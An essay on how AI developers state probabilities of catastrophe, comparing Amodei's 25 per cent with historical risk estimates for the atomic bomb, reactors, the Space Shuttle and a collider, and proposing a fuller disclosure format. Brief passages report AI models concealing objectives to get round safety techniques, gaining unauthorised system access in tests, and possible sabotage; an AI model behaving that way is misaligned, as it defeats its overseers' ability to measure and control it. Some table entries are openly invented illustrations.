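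The risk section in Anthropic's filing is more useful than a percentage. Mills puts it at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risks out of 335. The company told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned. It also said that the models' abilities might advance faster than it can develop safety measures, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. An outsider can investigate most of these claims but has no way to investigate "25 per cent".

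A company can be sued for leaving out a danger but rarely for mentioning too many, so prospectuses tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common. A reader of 93 pages cannot easily tell whether the company worries more about extinction or about the supply of computer chips.

State of AI predicted in September that the lawyers would restate the danger to humanity as dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and lost reputation. It was about half right, because the filing does name the danger to humanity, but Boston 25 News quotes many passages that end with harm to Anthropic's business. Investors need to know about that harm, and they are the readers the law protects. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) objects that nobody asked the people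 who own no shares but will bear the same danger.

Liability makes a company's public statements more trustworthy, because false ones are expensive. It also discourages the company from stating anything it cannot defend in court, and a probability of extinction is extremely hard to defend.

### Telling listeners about the conflict of interest

If developers go on stating numbers without liability, one possible remedy is to tell listeners about the developers' interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), with discouraging results.

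Their participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from another participant who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In half of the cases where advisers earned more for high guesses, the guesser learned how the adviser was paid.

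| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewards high guesses, guesser not told | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewards high guesses, guesser told | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 on average, compared with $3 for those who did not know. But the advisers had raised their advice by about $4, so the extra discount was too small and the guesses were further from the truth. Advisers earned more when they disclosed the conflict, and guessers earned less.

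Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel morally permitted to exaggerate, since the guessers had been warned. It also gave them a practical reason to exaggerate, because they expected the guessers to discount whatever they said. But the guessers found it hard to ignore a number once they had heard it.

The experiment used small sums and pairs of strangers who would never deal with each other again. An executive who speaks in public for years has a reputation to lose, and reporters can compare what he tells different audiences. Disclosure can also work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest often chose to avoid it, and gave better advice. The head of an AI company cannot easily avoid his conflict without giving away his shares or resigning.

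Hiding the conflict would not have protected the guessers either, since those who knew nothing about it also guessed too high. But the result suggests that a disclosure such as "the speaker owns shares in the company" is unlikely to let the public correct a headline number. The guessers corrected by too little even though they knew that their advisers wanted them to guess high. People who hear Amodei's 25 per cent do not even agree on whether to correct it upwards or downwards.

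## Four earlier risk numbers given by those who ran the risk

Physicists, engineers and officials gave numerical estimates of the dangers of their own projects long before AI developers did, and later events or outside reviewers have tested some of those estimates. Four well-documented cases concern the first atomic bomb, American nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and a particle collider. They show how such an estimate can fail but not how often, because they are a poor sample. They are well documented because people argued over the numbers, and many other estimates by interested parties have probably held up well without historians studying them.

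### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

During the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American bomb project, that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse the hydrogen in seawater or the nitrogen in the air. According to Nautilus, the fear was that the reaction would then spread until the whole atmosphere was a fireball.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculations put the chance slightly lower. If she reported him correctly, Compton supplied both the estimate and the highest risk he would accept for humanity, and the two were almost equal.

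Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the figure of three in a million (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). He thought Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected Buck.

The technical report on the question contains no probability. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it in 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the heated air would lose as radiation. When they were unsure of a value, they assumed the more dangerous one. The losses always exceeded the gains, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but conceded that the air might burn in some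 more complicated way and that their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He believed the 1946 analysis had shown definitively that a bomb could not create the conditions for ignition, so there was no probability to estimate. He had been a little more cautious after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that any possibility of igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

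The public heard of the figure 14 years after the test, and Kent found no sign that the magazine's readers objected. The test's outcome was almost no evidence of whether Compton was right, because with a risk of three in a million, the atmosphere would have survived in 999,997 cases out of a million.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated US nuclear power, polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", at around one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that nobody knew "or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

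In 1972 the commission set out to calculate the figure after all, partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed 60 people, about ten of them commission employees, for three years. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over the project before it was finished and published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

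No reactor of the type Rasmussen studied had yet melted down, so his team had no accidents to count and instead analysed the failures that could lead to one, with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the faulty pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had failure records for many of these parts, which the team combined into a probability for the whole reactor.

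The calculation is sensitive to causes of failure that parts share. Suppose emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire in a shared cable room, both fail about once in 900 attempts.

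The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by 1980. The executive summary gives no range next to this figure. Notes under its charts of fatal accidents give the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five either way. Applied to the core melt figure, that would give a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

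Those charts showed that other human-caused accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, but the charts included only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year would cause 170 cancers a year, most of them over several decades.

Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". But the regulator said in its press release that the risk was "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

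After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, the regulator appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, including critics of the study, defenders of it and people new to it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk by giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, but might also have understated it by underestimating shared causes of failure.

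The reviewers were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They also found the study so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check it. They criticized the executive summary most harshly, calling it a poor description of the rest of the study, though it was by far the most widely read part. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that nobody could tell.

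In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the critique to every known recipient of the study, in the United States and abroad, and to include it with every copy they distributed from then on.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that period was 1.5 per cent. At 1 in 4,000, it was about 7 per cent. The accident is therefore some evidence that the 1 in 20,000 figure was too low, but one accident is not enough to establish a rate.

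Defenders of the study continued to think its risk estimates were too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high. The company had worked on the original study and so was hardly neutral, but its analysts also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience, cites a milder judgment from the electricity industry's research institute, which accepted that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so.

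Engineers later found kinds of failure that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised, including leaking seals on coolant pumps. They also found new ways to bring a failing reactor under control. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed five plants, it advised caution about any core-damage figure below 1 in 100,000 per year because of the remaining uncertainties.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate in physics, sat on the presidential commission on the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied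 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The range safety officer, whose job included destroying rockets that went off course, gave the estimate closest to a measurement. Of the nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights he had examined, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. With allowances for early mistakes in new designs and for NASA's extra care with parts, a failure rate of 1 in 100 seemed achievable.

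Managers objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and relied on "engineering judgment". Feynman asked why the engineers' judgement was so different if that was the source of the managers' figure. He noted in his appendix that the managers also appealed to history when it suited them. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals that later failed on Challenger. NASA officials took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the seals would hold, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*.

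NASA depended on Congress for its budget. *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Feynman believed the agency had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. He thought that astronauts, like test pilots, ought to know their risks. Of the people exposed in these four cases, the crew, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, were the most like patients who can refuse an operation, because any of them could have refused to fly.

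The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. If the engineers had been right, it would have been 39 per cent. The managers' number is not reasonably defensible after that, but the record doesn't establish the true one. Even if the risk was the same on every flight, which is doubtful because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after 1986, two losses are consistent with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20.

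### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was built to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999, before it started, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that such a machine might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and absorb them until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought this outcome "not plausible", but he had called the production of strangelets a "quite respectable possibility", and questions about safety multiplied in the press, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

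Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to report on the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) names them as Wilczek himself, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), Sandweiss had already led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven and found none. Busza led one of the new collider's experiments. All four knew the physics well, but they were judging a machine that physicists in their own field wanted to use.

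In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the four physicists concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. They also calculated an upper limit on its probability from the Moon's survival of 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. The limit depends on how strangelets would form and whether they would survive the impact. In the first version of the report, three sets of assumptions gave limits of about 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life. The physicists said even the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error".

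A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which astronomers observe exploding stars to derive an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk that a ten-year run of the collider would destroy the Earth. The group added that the collider would therefore be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent noticed that this was a mistake, because that period contains 50 million ten-year runs. If each carried a risk of 1 in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 per cent.

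Kent's main criticism was that a probability can be small while the expected loss is large. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die, then about 6 billion:

(1 ÷ 50 million) × 6 billion = 120

Multiplied by the world's population, Brookhaven's weakest limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 600,000 expected deaths. The four physicists later revised the limit to 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000. Kent was sure that the government would never have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

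Kent's figure of 120 deaths came from an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and he agreed that the true risk was exactly zero if current physics was right. De Rujula would have had a point if Kent had been predicting those deaths. But someone who offers only the limit as reassurance is asking people to accept any risk up to it, and those people can fairly ask how many deaths to expect if the risk is that high.

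Kent also compared the limits with a standard based on British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed a risk of about one in a million per year for an accident that would typically kill around five people. Scaled up to an accident that would kill 6 billion people, the acceptable risk is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count equally, and humanity could last another billion years at about its present size, the acceptable risk falls to about 10⁻²².

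Few large projects could show that they meet such a standard, and Kent considered the objection that requiring it would halt progress. He thought it was too soon to give up on it, because more research before the collider started could have tightened the limits considerably. Others said he had ignored the experiment's benefits. He replied that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the public had been told that this risk was negligible.

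After Kent's criticisms, the four physicists removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also admitted that all limits of this kind could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, as Kent (2000) observed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Kent understood that the government had given its approval partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again or to tell the press about the changes. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

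The collider began running in 2000 and did no harm. Almost everyone, including Kent, expected this, and it would have been the likely outcome even if the risk had been as high as the weakest limit allowed.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Event | Number and range | Speaker's interest | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Burning of the atmosphere or oceans | About 3 in a million, with no range | Building the weapon in wartime | None of the figure until decades later |
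| Reactors | Core melt, per reactor per year | 1 in 20,000, with a factor of five in notes to charts | The agency that began the study promoted nuclear power | A mixed panel, two to three years after publication |
| Shuttle | Loss of vehicle and crew, per flight | 1 in 100,000 from managers, about 1 in 100 from engineers | NASA needed money from Congress | A presidential commission, after seven deaths |
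| Collider | Destruction of the Earth, over ten years | Upper limits from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 10,000 | The laboratory chose the panel from its own field | Kent, on his own initiative, before the collider ran |

A reader who knew only that each speaker had an interest would have corrected some of these numbers badly. The reader would have been right to raise the NASA managers' figure, but probably wouldn't have thought to raise it a thousandfold. If Bethe was right, raising Compton's figure would have made it less accurate. Seven experts spent a year on Rasmussen's figure and could not determine whether it was too high or too low. A more common fault was claiming to know too much. Compton gave a number that no calculation supported, Rasmussen's error bands were too narrow, and the Brookhaven physicists thought a limit of 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin.

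Critics could check three of the four numbers against records or stated reasoning. Lewis and colleagues had Rasmussen's fault trees, Feynman had launch records, and Kent had the assumptions about cosmic rays. Compton left no similar material, so Bethe could only say that the figure was far too large.

Like Compton, Amodei gave no calculation for his figure of 25 per cent that a reviewer could examine. But his figure is higher than those of Compton, Rasmussen, NASA's managers and the Brookhaven panel, which were low enough to support going ahead. Some AI developers and their staff state numbers that sound like reasons to stop. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade is over 33,000 times the risk at which Compton said he would have abandoned the bomb. Kent's method of multiplying the probability by the world's population gives more than 800 million expected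 deaths.

A hidden flaw can make a tiny risk estimate thousands of times too low, as in Ord and colleagues' example, whereas an estimate of 10 per cent can be at most ten times too low but thousands of times too high. The shuttle and collider estimates are therefore weak evidence that a developer's 10 per cent is too low. Compton's figure may be the closer precedent, because he was one of those in charge and had strong reason to reassure people, yet he still seems to have given a figure far higher than the physics supported.

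## What a disclosure would need to contain

A developer who wanted to let outsiders test his figure, as critics tested Rasmussen's, would have to publish much more than the figure itself. There are no established rules for disclosing a probability of extinction, but existing rules on what to tell space tourists, shareholders and readers of climate reports each cover part of the problem.

### What space tourists must be told

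An American company that sells seats on a rocket must get each passenger's informed consent before it takes payment. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses private launches, introduced this requirement in *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006), following a 2004 act of Congress.

Under 14 CFR 460.45, as worded in FAA (2016), a spaceflight company must tell passengers in writing about every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them. It must also tell them that there are unknown hazards and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must state how many people have flown in space, how many of them died or were seriously injured, and how often its own vehicle has flown and had accidents. All of this must be understandable to someone with no technical training. Passengers can then ask questions, and they sign a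 statement that they understand the risk and are flying voluntarily.

The company does not have to give a probability of death. An unnamed commenter on a marked-up copy of the FAA's *Guidance on Informing Crew and Space Flight Participants of Risk* (2017) wanted one, in the form "1 in [#]", so that passengers could compare space flight with scuba diving or skydiving. The commenter also warned that private space flight was too new for accurate comparisons, which need many flights and not just predicted failure rates.

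A count of past accidents can also mislead. When Challenger took off in January 1986, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a death. A passenger who knew only that could not have judged whether the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 or the managers' 1 in 100,000 was closer to the truth, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights. Hearing about the eroded seals would have told her much more. The FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft that would replace the 2017 guidance, advises companies to review what went wrong on every flight, even those where nobody was harmed, and to decide whether passengers need to know. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of the occasions when a system got round its controls and did little damage.

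These duties protect only people who choose to board. People on the ground never sign anything, so American law protects them by denying a company a licence unless it shows that it can launch without endangering the public. The commenter on the 2017 guidance gives the limit as a risk of 1 in a million for any one person. Nearly everyone exposed to the risk from AI is in the position of the people on the ground. Hubinger's 10 per cent is 100,000 times that limit, and a rocket company could not get a licence for a launch that risky by describing the risk well.

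### When a sincere opinion misleads

The rule for space tourists deals mainly with facts, but Amodei's 25 per cent was an opinion. The leading U.S. case on misleading statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing home residents and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. When it offered shares to the public, it wrote that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares claimed that the company had misled them.

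The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can reasonably assume that an opinion in a share offering has some basis. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without asking a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite, it can mislead investors by leaving that out, even if it believes the statement. The judges did not decide whether Omnicare had done this, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

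By this reasoning, a precise opinion can mislead more easily than a vague one. The court imagined one chief executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in her warehouse, and another who says she believes she has enough to meet demand. A reasonable person would expect more investigation behind the first statement. Similarly, "25 per cent" suggests that somebody worked it out, while "a serious risk" does not. If the percentage was a guess, a developer who put it in a share offering would be wise to say so.

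The rule has limits. Investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting facts, so a company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Anyone who sues must identify particular facts the company left out, and cannot simply complain that it gave no reasons. The judges also contrasted formal filings with the "off-the-cuff" opinions of daily life. Amodei's answer to a question on a stage was closer to an off-the-cuff opinion.

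Omnicare warned that companies facing this kind of liability would stop publishing their opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court was not worried, because sellers have a strong incentive to promote what they sell. That is a good answer for opinions that help to sell shares, but it is less reassuring for a probability of extinction. Anthropic's prospectus seems to contain no such probability.

### Likelihood and confidence

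The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises climate research for governments, and it needs hundreds of scientists to describe uncertainty in the same way. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told them to distinguish likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, and set out a scale for likelihood.

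| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has five grades, from "very low" to "very high". It depends on how good the evidence for a finding is and how much experts agree, and readers are not supposed to convert it to a probability.

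On the likelihood scale, Amodei's 25 per cent chance of a bad outcome is "unlikely", and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "very unlikely". These words are too coarse for a disaster that many people would refuse to risk even at 0.1 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer exact ranges where the evidence allows, and note that readers may interpret the words differently depending on how bad the outcome is. They also advise giving the chance of survival as well as the chance of death, because people react worse to a 10 per cent chance of death than to a 90 per cent chance of survival. Amodei did something similar when he also gave a 75 per cent chance of things going well.

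The IPCC's guidance on uncertainty tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Irving compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, but a listener cannot tell whether he had weighed strong evidence on both sides or had very little on either.

If applied strictly, the guidance would keep most headline numbers out of a climate report. Authors may state the probability of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If the processes behind the event are poorly known or impossible to measure, authors should not give even a level of confidence, but should describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", and explain what the outcome depends on. Extinction by AI seems to belong in this last category.

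But the same guidance recommends providing information about unlikely outcomes with severe or irreversible effects, in numbers if possible and in words if not. It also recommends judging a cause and its effect separately. For example, an expert might be highly confident that a superintelligent system with hostile goals would be dangerous but have little idea whether anyone will build one.

"Confidence" can mean several things. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), a paper on national security, distinguishes how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information would change the estimate. These can vary independently, so new information may still do little to change an estimate that rests on unreliable evidence. In one of the paper's experiments, each kind of confidence had its own effect on how national security professionals judged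 a high-stakes decision. In another, inexperienced forecasters consistently distinguished the three in their own forecasts. That is encouraging, but following these distinctions in someone else's forecast may be harder.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also defend the single number in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30 or 40 per cent to 95, and President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one clearer figure. That is reasonable advice for officials briefing a president, who can question them before he decides. But the people exposed to the risks of AI cannot question Amodei, so they need the range as well.

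### A list of contents

Together with the law of medical consent and the problems described in earlier sections, these models suggest a disclosure with eleven parts.

1. The event, the time span and the conditions. People need to know whether the figure refers to extinction, by what date, and whether it assumes that someone builds the technology or that governments control it.
2. A range, a best estimate and the weight of evidence. Tom decides by the worst credible estimate and Maya by the best single one, and both need to know whether there is more than a hunch behind them.
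3. The evidence for a catastrophe and, separately, the evidence against it. Without both, nobody can tell good evidence of safety from ignorance, as Lohn's triplets show.
4. Other credible estimates, including those of the speaker's own staff. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own judgements before they discuss them.
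5. The method and the speaker's past estimates, including forecasts that someone has been able to check. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a dispute over whether national security officials tend to be too confident or too cautious. Without a record, a listener can't tell which way to correct a particular speaker.
6. The speaker's stake and its size. The experiment with jars of coins suggests that this won't let people correct the number, but it gives them a reason to seek a second opinion.
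7. The expected benefits and who would receive them. Maya's threshold was 5 per cent because she considered a catastrophe 19 times as bad as the benefits were good. If she expected to receive only half of those benefits, it would fall to 0.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 2.6 per cent.
8. The alternatives, including delay. The danger of doing without AI needs a range as much as the danger of building it.
9. What would change the estimate, and by how much. People can use this to judge whether waiting is worthwhile, and later to see whether the speaker changed his mind when he said he would.
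10. Who has checked the estimate, who chose them and where they disagreed. At Brookhaven, the laboratory's director chose the panel.
11. How the exposed people can refuse, and by when. If they can't, the document should make that clear, so that nobody mistakes it for a request for permission.

The spaceflight rule does not require a company to describe the benefits of the trip or the alternatives to it. A passenger hardly needs this information, because she knows why she wants to go and can stay at home. It matters more in a disclosure from an AI developer, because people may not want the benefits and can't avoid the risk.

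### The 25 per cent, rewritten

Amodei's answer could become a disclosure like the one below. The entries marked "public" come from his own statements or published reports. Those marked "invented" only illustrate the form, and he has not said or endorsed any of them.

| Part | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Things go "really, really badly" | Public |
| Event, defined | Extinction (5%), permanent loss of control with survivors (12%), or another disaster from which people never recover (8%) | Invented |
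| Time span | Until the end of 2045 | Invented |
| Conditions | Five chances in six that someone builds very powerful AI. If so, a risk of 4% with strict controls and 56% without, and an even chance of each. No risk if nobody builds it | Invented |
| Best estimate | 25% | Public |
| Range | 10 to 40% | Invented |
| Weight of evidence | Limited evidence, low agreement | Invented |
| Evidence for | AI models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and have become better at getting round some safety techniques | Public |
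| Evidence against | Analysts at RAND think a threat of extinction would build up slowly enough for people to respond | Public |
| Other estimates | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters' median 0.38%. Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: AI researchers' median 10%. AI takeover after the fastest development: Christiano, about 50% | Public |
| Method | Personal judgement, with no model | Invented |
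| Past revisions | In 2026 he stopped giving an overall figure and described two paths | Public |
| Stake | Co-founder, chief executive and part-owner of Anthropic | Public |
| Benefits | Cures for several major diseases by 2040, first in rich countries | Invented |
| Alternatives | A five-year delay would lower the risk to 15% and postpone the cures by five years | Invented |
| What would change it | There is one chance in four that researchers will have a reliable test for hidden goals by 2030. With the test the estimate would fall to 10%, and without it the estimate would rise to 30% | Invented |
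| Checked by | Nobody outside Anthropic | Invented |
| Refusal | No individual can refuse. Some exposed people can vote for politicians who might restrict AI | Public |

A reader can check whether the figures are consistent. The average of 4 and 56 per cent is 30, and five-sixths of 30 is 25. The weighted average of the two estimates for 2030 is also 25 per cent, since a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 30 is 25. A speaker who had not thought about the conditions would probably give figures that fail this check.

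The extra entries could also change someone's decision. Suppose a woman would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 per cent. If she hears only "25 per cent", she will probably refuse. In the table, extinction accounts for a fifth of the risk. If that share is the same in every case, the risk of extinction is 0.8 per cent with strict controls and 11.2 per cent without them. She could then accept the technology under strict controls and refuse it otherwise, and her representatives could act on that position.

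If she judges by the top of the range, she will refuse in both cases. The top figure for overall risk, 40 per cent, is 1.6 times the best estimate. If every other figure rises in proportion, the risk of extinction with strict controls is 1.28 per cent.

### What developers publish now

Developers already publish much more than headline numbers. They usually release a new model with a system card, which reports its abilities, its test results and the precautions they have taken. Recent system cards rate the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as "low" or "very low". In a separate 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

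Such a rating is consistent with Amodei's 25 per cent, because it applies to one existing model, while he was talking about AI in general. Hubinger also distinguished existing models from later ones. But a reader who sees only "very low" may take it as reassurance about AI in general.

A phrase such as "very low" also has no fixed meaning. One developer might use it for a risk of one in a million and another for a risk of one in fifty. The climate panel's scale at least defines "very unlikely" as any probability up to 10 per cent.

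Of the items on the list, these reports are strongest on evidence and method. Outside reviewers have also examined some of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and broadly agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. The reports are much weaker on other people's estimates, who would receive the benefits, delay, and how anyone could refuse.

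The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, including loss of control, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. They may give the estimate as a word, such as "moderate". They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so officials at the AI Office may know much more about the risks than the people exposed to them.

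California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which Amodei cited in his reply to Sacks, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They do not have to give a probability. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so developers can summarize their assessments of "catastrophic risk" without mentioning extinction.

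SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This gives the public a weaker version of the protection that the U.S. Supreme Court described for investors. A developer can defend a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, whereas a company that sells shares can be liable for an innocent omission. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Amodei's 25 per cent estimate would probably not break this rule, because he was giving his opinion of AI in general.

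### Too much to read

One objection to the full disclosure is that hardly anyone would read it. Few people finish a hospital consent form, and Anthropic's 93 pages of risks were too long for most investors to read.

A developer could put a short summary first and the details after it. For the table above, the summary might be: "My best guess is a 25 per cent chance that by 2045 AI causes a disaster people never recover from, and about a fifth of that is the chance of extinction. If we build it under strict controls, I would say 4 per cent. These are guesses, and other informed people give much lower or higher figures. I make money if we go ahead." This takes about 20 seconds to read. The specifics are invented, except for the 25 per cent and the developer's financial interest.

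The spaceflight rules take a similar approach. The FAA lets a company disclose a hazard in the propulsion system without describing the faulty pump, partly because too much detail can make a document harder for a layperson to understand. Passengers can ask for more information about past accidents.

Whoever writes the summary of a layered document decides what most people learn, and the summary can be a poor guide to the rest, as Rasmussen's executive summary was to his study. A rule could require the summary to state the range, the speaker's interest and the lack of evidence, and outside reviewers could check the summary as carefully as the calculations.

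Even a good summary can't guarantee understanding. The FAA describes a passenger's chance to ask questions as a kind of "cognizance test". That works for the few people on a rocket, but a developer couldn't practically take questions from eight billion. It could instead test the summary on a sample of the public and publish the results, including how many people thought the 25 per cent was a measured rate. If most did, the developer would need to rewrite the summary.

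### More numbers without more knowledge

The rewritten disclosure contains many more numbers than Amodei gave, but he would learn nothing about AI by filling them in. The 4 per cent for strict controls is no better supported than the 25 per cent. It might even look more credible, because a listener would assume someone had calculated it, as with the 1.3 million televisions.

The best remedy is to leave out numbers the speaker cannot defend. If Amodei has no idea how much a delay would reduce the risk, the entry should read "no estimate". A space company likewise has to admit there are hazards it does not know about, without guessing how many.

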